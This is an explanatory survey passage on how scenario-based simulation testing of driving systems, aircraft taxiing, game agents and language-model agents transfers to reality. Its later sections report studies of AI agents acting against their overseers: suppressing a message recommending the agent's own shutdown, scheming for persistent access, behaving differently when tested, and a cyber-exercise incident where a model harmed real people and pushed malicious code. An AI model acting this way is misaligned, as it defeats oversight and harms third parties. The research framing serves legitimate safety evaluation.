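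The team plotted the robustness values against the parameters and picked seven cases for the track. Two came from the main cluster of failures. Three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed and were surrounded by other passes. Other failures occurred at long starting delays, but the team didn't test them on the track because the equipment couldn't reproduce them easily.

A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs, which is why the team was so selective.

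| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on track | Smallest distance, simulation | Smallest distance, track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.9–2.2 m | 1.6–6.2 m |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4.1–5.9 m | 1.9–14.4 m |
| Safe, among other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5.5–6.0 m | 2.8–9.0 m |

Of the runs that simulation had marked as unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the others were safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If all 23 runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They weren't quite independent, though, because the eight runs in the first row repeated just two cases. The individual percentages are also very uncertain. Even if the runs were independent, the 62.5% could be anything from about 24% to 91%.

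The distances transferred much less well than the verdicts. One case passed in simulation with 5.85 metres between the centres, but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Its simulated distance was almost the same as that of the safest case (5.95 metres), but it had failures nearby in the parameter space. It therefore seems wise to consider a case's neighbours as well as its own score when choosing track tests.

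Some of the disagreement came from the track tests. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position. On the simulation side, Fremont and colleagues list sparser laser data, artificial images, simplified physics and a different computer running Apollo.

To remove the errors in the dummy's timing, they simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. After allowing for shifts in timing, the simulated paths still differed from the real ones by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 metres. The five repeats differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres, so run-to-run variation explains little of the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

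The team also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find out what went wrong. In four, Apollo's planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. These are the team's best explanations, and they cover only the track runs. A case could be unsafe in simulation and on the track for different reasons, and comparing only the verdicts would not reveal that.

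### Searching recorded data for the same scene

Track tests are slow, and companies already have large collections of labelled recordings. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) therefore use the Scenic program to search such recordings. For example, if a perception system fails in simulation when a car stands 4 to 10 metres ahead, the search finds real images of that situation, and the tester can check whether the system fails on those too.

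An image matches if the program could have generated its label, which lists the objects and their positions, directions and types. The search works like this:

1. It pairs each object in the program with a different object in the label. The label may contain extra objects.
2. It takes the features in order of dependence, such as the Ego's position before that of a car placed ahead of it. For each, a solver checks whether the program could have produced the labelled value.
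3. It checks the `require` lines.
4. If anything fails, it tries another pairing. The image matches if at least one pairing passes every check.

A scene passes the test if it is possible under the program, however unlikely. Normal distributions rule out no value, so a program that places a car `Normal(2, 0.1)` metres to the left will also match a car 30 metres to the left, unless another part of the program excludes it. A tester who reuses a simulation program as a query should replace such distributions with ranges.

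The search also can't filter by any feature that the labels leave out. The labels in nuScenes, the collection of recordings the team used, gave only position, direction and type. If the simulated failure depended on a lit indicator, the matching images would include cars with and without one, and good performance on them wouldn't rule out the failure on real roads.

Kim and colleagues compared the search with three people who looked through 700 images for five scenarios. The search found every image that all three people had chosen, plus some they had missed. For pedestrians at a junction, it returned 58 images, but eight were wrong because the labels put a pedestrian in the junction who was on the pavement. The search took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, while a person needed about an hour for all five. It was therefore no quicker than a person, but it required no human attention.

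One of the five scenarios was a cut-in, and neither the search nor the people found an example. The team had excluded images with more than four objects, which probably removed much of the dense traffic. Still, the data may contain no example of a rare failure. When a search finds nothing, the tester at least knows what to record next.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that searches recordings for behaviour over time. A recording matches if the program could have produced the labelled behaviour for a chosen number of consecutive time steps. The search judged 16 of 20 videos correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and nine for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models from 2024. Its mistakes again came from bad labels, such as those that showed a car switching from a left turn to a right turn. The number of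 possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of objects, and with eight objects the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

Both studies tested only the search. Neither ran a perception system on the matching real images and compared its errors with those on synthetic ones, so they provide no evidence about how often simulated failures persist. That comparison would need many matches. With the 50 correct pedestrian images, an error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Recordings don't react to the Ego, so even a large collection could confirm a perception error but not the resulting crash.

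### Running the same scenarios in two simulators

If the same test gives different results in two simulators, at least one of them does not match the real road. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing it. A search program produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, and the team reran each set in the other. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

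| Found in | Unsafe there | Also unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34.1%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (89.8%) |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that didn't repeat, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian after all. The movement of the simulated car and pedestrian therefore caused more of the disagreement than the sensors did. Some failures were also likely to disappear because the search had picked scenarios for being extreme in one particular simulator.

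The best predictor of failure also differed between the simulators. It was the car's speed in PreScan and the pedestrian's direction and speed in Pro-SiVIC. The only pattern Borg and colleagues found in both was that the system failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

One remedy is to search for scenarios that fail in two simulators at once. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares this joint search with other searches, using three lane-keeping systems and three simulators. On average, 70% of the failures from the joint search repeated in the third simulator. Searches in a single simulator scored 47%, but their failures had to repeat in both of the other simulators. If a failure has a 70% chance of repeating in each of two simulators independently, it repeats in both 49% of the time, so the stricter check could account for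 the whole difference. A method that searches two simulators separately and then merges the results is a fairer comparison, and it reached 65%.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99% of the failures repeated for one lane-keeping system and 25% for another. A failure that repeats in all three simulators could still be a false alarm, for instance if all three draw lane markings unrealistically.

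### Mixing real and simulated parts

Tests can also combine a real car with simulated surroundings, which helps to show where a disagreement comes from. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks in four set-ups:

| Set-up | Car's movement | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
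| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles pasted in |
| Reality | Real | Real |

Differences in perception changed the driving more than differences in movement did, and only mixed reality reproduced the failures of the real drives. This study and the one using PreScan and Pro-SiVIC compare different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model car moving slowly indoors puts little strain on its tyres and suspension, so physics may matter more for a full-size car braking on a wet motorway.

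Another approach is to rebuild the simulated world from recordings of real streets. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs, fitted to photographs so a computer can draw the scene from new angles. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tests what this adds by comparing a real drive with two simulated versions, one with CARLA's ordinary graphics and one with splatting. Both versions use the same rebuilt road and parked cars, so a difference between them probably comes from the rendering.

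*DecoupleGS* (2026) reports results for UniAD, a neural driving system, on real images and on copies reconstructed by four simulators. The average error in UniAD's planned paths was 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 to 1.15 metres on the copies. The smallest time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds. All four simulators made UniAD look worse than it was, which would tend to produce false alarms. UniAD's plans didn't affect the images it received next, so the test can't show how such errors build up during a drive.

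### Learned world models as simulators

A world model is a neural network, trained largely on video, that predicts what the cameras will show after each action. When used as a simulator, it needs no hand-built 3D models, but it also has no explicitly written physics. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks the simulated images by giving a driving planner real frames and simulated versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99% of frames. This is reassuring for ordinary frames, but a dangerous cut-in could easily be among the 1% where the decisions differed.

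Developers mostly want world models for ranking versions of their software. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that its ranking of six versions matched real-vehicle tests for two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score is better on one scale and worse on the other. With only six versions, these correlations are imprecise. Ignoring the sign, the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. Other developers publish less. *X-World 1.6* (2026) says road testers noticed improvements after training in its world model, but gives no figures.

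There is more detail on robot arms. In *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), a world model put four versions of a robot's control software in the right order but got their success rates wrong:

| Version | World model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 87.1% |

Each version had 36 runs in the world model, and version 3 beat version 2 by one success, 21 to 20. Their order could easily have been reversed, even though the real difference was almost 17 points.

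### Which claims survive best

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains how a simulator can get every success rate wrong and still rank correctly. For two versions A and B,

simulated difference = real difference + (error for A − error for B).

If the simulator underrates both by 20 points, the errors cancel. The order is wrong only if the errors differ by more than the versions do, and in the opposite direction. This happened in *PrimeSim* (2026), which compared two world models with a conventional robot simulator. One ranked all eight versions correctly. The other underrated the three best ones by different amounts:

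| Success in conventional simulator | Underrated by | Success in world model |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

The best version came out last of the three, although the correlation over all eight was 0.91. Rankings are thus fairly dependable for versions that differ a lot, but much less so for the last few candidates, which are close together and usually the ones that matter. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

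The same formula applies to the direction of an effect, with A and B as two conditions for the same software. Matched pairs help here because most of the simulator's errors affect both runs equally, which leaves any error in the feature being varied. For the cut-in, the effect of a closing gap depends mainly on positions and speeds, which simulators handle fairly well. The effect of brake lights depends on rendering, so the tester should check it with real images or a real car. Large effects with an obvious physical reason, such as high speed leaving less time to react, are probably the safest claims to carry over to the road. However, there is little direct evidence for this, and most of the patterns that Borg and colleagues found in one simulator didn't hold in the other.

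Absolute rates survive worst. In the Apollo study, 2% of the simulated cases were unsafe. Suppose a tester corrected that figure with the track results, counting 5 in 8 of the unsafe cases and 1 in 15 of the safe ones:

0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 ≈ 7.8%.

The corrected rate is almost four times as high. More than four fifths of it comes from one unsafe run, in a case the team chose because it was close to failures. Without that run, the estimate would drop to 1.3%.

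## Using the same methods on other learned agents

Scenic works with any simulator it can control. According to Fremont and colleagues, connecting a new one takes only a small world model and an interface. The results may not mean as much when the agent is a game-playing network or a language model.

### An aircraft on a runway

TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway, is similar to a driving system. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it, and a handwritten controller does the steering. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. The tests could start up to 8 metres away, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

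The Scenic program varied six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its sideways position, its heading, the time of day, the cloud type and the amount of rain. It sampled cloud type and rain together because only some cloud types occur with rain. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs in the flight simulator X-Plane and left the runway altogether in 9.1%.

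The team plotted the robustness values against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at the crossing with another runway. It was harder to explain why, under a clear sky, TaxiNet did very well at noon but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, when the image was still bright. Dark clouds made it worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm, so a chart that averaged over the time of day could have hidden much of their effect.

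The team noticed in the images that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and that clouds make it fainter. To test the shadow's effect, they kept the position and the clear sky fixed, varied only the time of day, and ran the series with and without X-Plane's shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is much better evidence than the original charts, and nobody could do the same test on a real airfield. The team also reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate. All of them then passed, so the controller did not cause the failures.

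Boeing hadn't told the testers which images it had used for training, so they found these weaknesses from TaxiNet's behaviour alone. They then retrained the network on new sets of images, each as large as the original set:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton draws from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
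| More images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The new images came from the same program as the tests, or a close variant of it, so the gain is evidence about this runway under these conditions. Other airports might give different results. The version in the last row did better at the crossing but worse than the two before it on the rest of the runway.

Finding the cause of a failure also didn't guarantee a fix. In a further experiment, the team trained the network from the second row for longer, with 20% more images. Ordinary extra images raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, but extra images of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

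### Footballers on the other side of the pitch

Azad, Kim and colleagues connected Scenic to Google Research Football, a simulated football game, in *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used Scenic programs for training as well as testing, so a program could also define the reward. They trained agents on short scenarios, usually with ten random seeds each, and then changed the distribution of starting positions while keeping the formation and the other players' behaviour the same.

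In one scenario, two attackers pass and shoot from the left side of the pitch. The trained agents averaged a goal difference of about 0.6, out of a maximum of 1, but did much worse when the same attack started on the right. Because a pitch is symmetrical, the mirrored attack should be no harder, so the drop probably comes from what the agents had learned. Other test scenarios let the players start from more places, which could also make the task harder.

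Scores fell noticeably in most attacking scenarios but much less in the defensive ones. Azad and colleagues suggest that this is because the defensive scenarios had more varied starting positions during training. This explanation is plausible, but attack and defence differ in many other ways. Training agents on the same scenario with narrow and wide starting distributions would test the explanation.

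The team also examined a ready-made agent that won full matches by an average of 6.99 goals. They placed two unmarked teammates near the opposing goal to see whether the agent would pass to them. The game's built-in players ran straight towards the ball, so the team wrote a behaviour in Scenic to keep the teammates near the goal. The agent's average goal difference in this scenario was 0.1. The team's scenarios generally end at the first goal, which limits the score to 1, so this result can't be compared directly with the full-match average. It is more useful to compare it with the 0.67 the agent scored on the same scenario after extra training on a mirror image of it.

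### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they were not trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the far right and then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

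Langosco and colleagues modified the game itself, but the experiment amounts to a scenario program with one freed parameter. In Scenic's notation, with an invented parameter name, the training and test programs would differ in one line:

```
param coin_position = 1.0          # training: right-hand end
param coin_position = Range(0, 1)  # test: anywhere in the level
```

With the first line, "reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour in every level. Generating more levels doesn't help tell the two goals apart, however varied the obstacles are.

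The success rate alone can misleadingly suggest that an agent has partly learned the right goal. In *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper that repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Its small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

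Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent was going right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something else, since its estimates were highest just before the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to them. As with driving agents, each such test rules out some goals and leaves others possible.

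The team also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour mattered more than shape. This test resembles the mixed cells in the brake-light example, where only one of two linked features is present.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin at any point in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In another maze, where the target was always near the top right corner during training, Langosco and colleagues had to enlarge the target area much more before the agent stopped relying on location.

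### Twelve factors in a language model's situation

A language-model agent reads instructions and documents and acts through tools, such as an email account. Its situation consists mostly of text. The work closest to the driving approach is *Propensity Inference* (2026), by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

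They built 11 test environments, each with an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions of which the humans involved would disapprove. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and could suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The team varied 12 factors:

- **Six strategic factors**, which affect whether misbehaviour would serve the agent's aims: a stated goal, a conflict between its values and those of the humans, a threat to replace or restrict it, human review of its actions, whether misbehaving would work, and whether its reasoning is private.
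- **Six other factors**: instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant text, the date, and the label for the agent's reasoning.

The factors have between two and eight values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. The team drew each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. That averages about 2,500 runs for each model in each environment, a tiny fraction of the combinations, but enough to estimate each factor's average effect. They fitted the formula

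P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂))),

where *b* is a base level for the model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor's current value. The contributions add up on the scale of log odds. An effect that doubles the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from a stated goal, a conflict of values, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict made a clear difference, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Strategic and other factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour overall. Whether misbehaving would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't acting mainly to achieve the outcome.

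One large effect shows why testers still need to read the transcripts. In one environment, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase, and the judge counts failing to send it as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict of values, but often failed to send it when there was one. The conflict clearly changed their behaviour, but in many of the cases where they didn't send the email, they had first asked the user for clarification, so the change may have been caution.

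The models rarely misbehaved at first, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to alter the environments to provoke misbehaviour. This creates the same problem as picking a single misread image and then varying it, because removing a threat could reduce the misbehaviour even if the threat hadn't caused it. The team therefore tested their alterations on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the results still come from environments altered to produce misbehaviour.

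### Four factors in 400 scenarios

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, varied fewer factors in many more situations. They studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with its task. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the team kept 400. They ran five models from 2024 and 2025 in seven set-ups, varying a long-term goal, pressure to succeed, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. Four of the set-ups make a complete factorial design for goal and pressure:

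| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | 22–32% schemed | 2–8 points more |
| Long-term goal | 74–81% schemed (four models) | little further increase |

The goal has by far the larger effect, but the meaning of that effect is unclear. In one example, the instructions tell a bank's security agent that its long-term goal is to establish persistent access and make itself hard to remove, so an agent that does this may just be following instructions.

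The team kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed when given a goal and a light hint. Järviniemi and colleagues warn about this kind of selection, which could exaggerate the effect of the goal. Two of the five tested models weren't used to select scenarios and showed a similar jump, so selection probably doesn't explain most of it.

The scoring is a bigger concern. A language model judged whether each run involved scheming, and Ruan and colleagues compared its labels with those of human annotators. Its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and its recall was 100%. These figures are possible together only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, so the comparison provides no evidence that it can recognise a run without scheming. This matters most for the low rates in the first row.

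### Which driving methods carry over

Both studies show that testers can declare parameters for text-based situations and get usable estimates of their effects. The usual alternative is to generate many different scenarios from a list of risks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates 100 candidate scenarios for each of 16 risk categories, guided by expert-written examples. This produces variety, but two such scenarios can differ in task, tools and wording at once. If an agent fails in one and not the other, the tester can't tell which difference mattered.

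*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining an operational design domain for general AI systems, as is done for automated vehicles. It points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for vehicles in general. The proposal seems workable for an agent that only filters email, but much harder to apply to an assistant that people use for almost anything. The paper argues by analogy and has no trial to support the proposal.

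Cross coverage works once the factors are declared. Even for two factors with eight values each, 2,500 random runs give an average of 39 runs per pair of values, without the planning that a covering array needs. But if the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, those 39 runs include only 0.4 cases on average, so a tester can cover every pair and still learn little about how the two factors interact. The formula used by Järviniemi and colleagues has no interaction terms.

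Some coverage measures for language-model agents don't count combinations. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates five separate coverage scores and combines them in a geometric mean. The result can be high even if most combinations of tools and language models are untested, and the Scenario Coverage Index for driving has a similar limitation.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) looks for unsafe patterns that existing safety tests miss. It found more of them as it generated more test cases, until the number levelled off. This may be because few patterns were left, or because the generator had stopped producing new kinds of test cases. Saha and colleagues write that STADA's approach, which covers the different ways a traffic rule can apply, would suit other fields with rich simulators, but they tested it only on driving.

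Matched pairs also work well in games. CoinRun builds each level from a seed, so a tester can replay the same level with only the coin moved. A shared seed helps less with language models, because changing the prompt also changes the probabilities of the words that follow, and the two runs soon diverge. Testers can still pair runs by scenario. In *SchemeArena*, three of the models schemed about five percentage points more often when told that their actions were monitored. If the runs were independent, each increase would be within the margin of error for 400 scenarios. But both conditions used the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might settle whether the effect is real.

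### Changing one thing in a text

A tester can switch off a simulated brake light without changing anything else in the scene. Changing only one thing in a text is harder. For example, adding a threat to a document also makes the document longer, changes its tone and draws attention away from other passages.

Järviniemi and colleagues had this problem in their own design. Their texts often described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs, but usually indicated more subtly whether misbehaving would work. That factor's small effect may therefore be partly due to how little text described it. Even adding text irrelevant to the behaviour under test increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, though it reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

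A tester can reduce the problem by writing several versions of each factor value, with different lengths and wording, and checking that the versions have similar effects. A neutral passage of the same length as the threat would be a useful control.

Fitting every factor into every situation can also be difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues considered this the main limit on how many truly different environments they could build. A conflict of values doesn't fit naturally into every office task, whereas a driving simulator can add rain to almost any road.

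### No natural traffic to compare with

Importance sampling needs the natural probability of each scenario. For cut-ins, testers can estimate it from recorded traffic. There is no comparable public record of how often deployed agents face a threat of replacement or a conflict with their users. Developers could perhaps count such cases in their own logs, but they would first have to define them.

Realism ratings don't measure how often a situation occurs in the real world. People who rated a sample of the *SchemeArena* scenarios gave the agents' roles 3.88 out of 4 for plausibility, but a plausible situation can still be very rare. Järviniemi and colleagues reweighted their data only to make each model count equally, so their results still aren't real-world rates.

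They concentrate on relative effects instead. This is sensible, since the direction of an effect is also more likely than an absolute rate to carry over from simulated to real roads. But relative effects aren't enough to judge a risk. Doubling the odds matters much more if the agent normally misbehaves in one task in 100 than in one in a million. If factors interact, the average effect of one can also depend on how often the others occur.

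### Agents that recognise a test

Driving software may respond to the look of a simulator, but a language model can also work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result. If it suspects a test in almost every run, testers can hardly compare its behaviour with and without suspicion, just as they could not isolate the effect of the indicator in the cut-in tests where it was always on. Testers look for suspicion partly in the model's written reasoning, which monitors also use to catch misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of models before release, several properties that allow such monitoring seem to be weakening.

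The same factors can also affect both a model's suspicion that it is being tested and its misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues analysed what made three Claude 4.5 models mention that they might be in a test. A conflict of values made this more likely, at most doubling the odds. Adding such a conflict therefore changes both the situation and how much it looks like a test, and its measured effect on misbehaviour includes the effects of both changes.

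cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for its own models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice that the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large this effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

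An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. In a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

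In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore can't assume that it would have behaved well if it had believed the people were real. The investigators recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

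Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training or awareness of being tested could explain it. A tester could treat the signs of a test as another factor, for example by replacing obviously invented company names with realistic ones. As with the indicator, this works only for signs the tester has thought of. If the model still recognises the test from something else, it would behave well in every run under either explanation.
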